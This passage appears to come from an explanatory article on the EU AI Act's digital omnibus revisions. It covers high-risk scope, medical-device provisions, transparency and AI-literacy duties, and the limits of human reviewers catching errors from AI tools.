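| Commission guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | Due by 2 September 2027 |

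Many specialised tools fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III lists AI that helps judges to research and interpret the law, but not the same tool used in an ordinary law firm. A certified medical device such as Prof. Valmed will probably fall under the 2028 date. The Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, even one based outside Europe, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

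The Act's requirements for medical devices may also become lighter. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including those on accuracy and oversight. A model of device already on the market before the 2028 date can also stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Replacing a product's underlying language model would seem to be a significant change, but the regulation doesn't give that example.

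Some transparency duties already apply. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the postponement doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. Their providers must make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, but the user doesn't learn from this how often it is wrong.

In the same regulation, the European Union weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which covers every organisation that provides or uses AI, including law firms. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The EU's reason was that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies.

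There is modest evidence that AI literacy helps. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right. Few other traits showed this pattern. But participants rated their own knowledge and received no training, so the experiment can't show that a course would have the same effect.

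The Act relies on the user's judgement, much as the FDA's guidance does. A reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias can still catch only 20% of a tool's errors, and the German experiment gives little reason to expect a general warning to help much. The accuracy figure in the instructions also describes the system working alone. In the worked example, a buyer would see error rates of 6% and 10% and choose the specialised tool, without learning that more of its errors would go uncaught.

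Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, an organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the same rule applied to the specialised tool in the example, and two reviewers each caught 20% of its errors independently, about 38 errors would get through instead of 48. But two reviewers who trust a tool for the same reasons may skip the same checks, and if they missed exactly the same errors, 48 would still get through.
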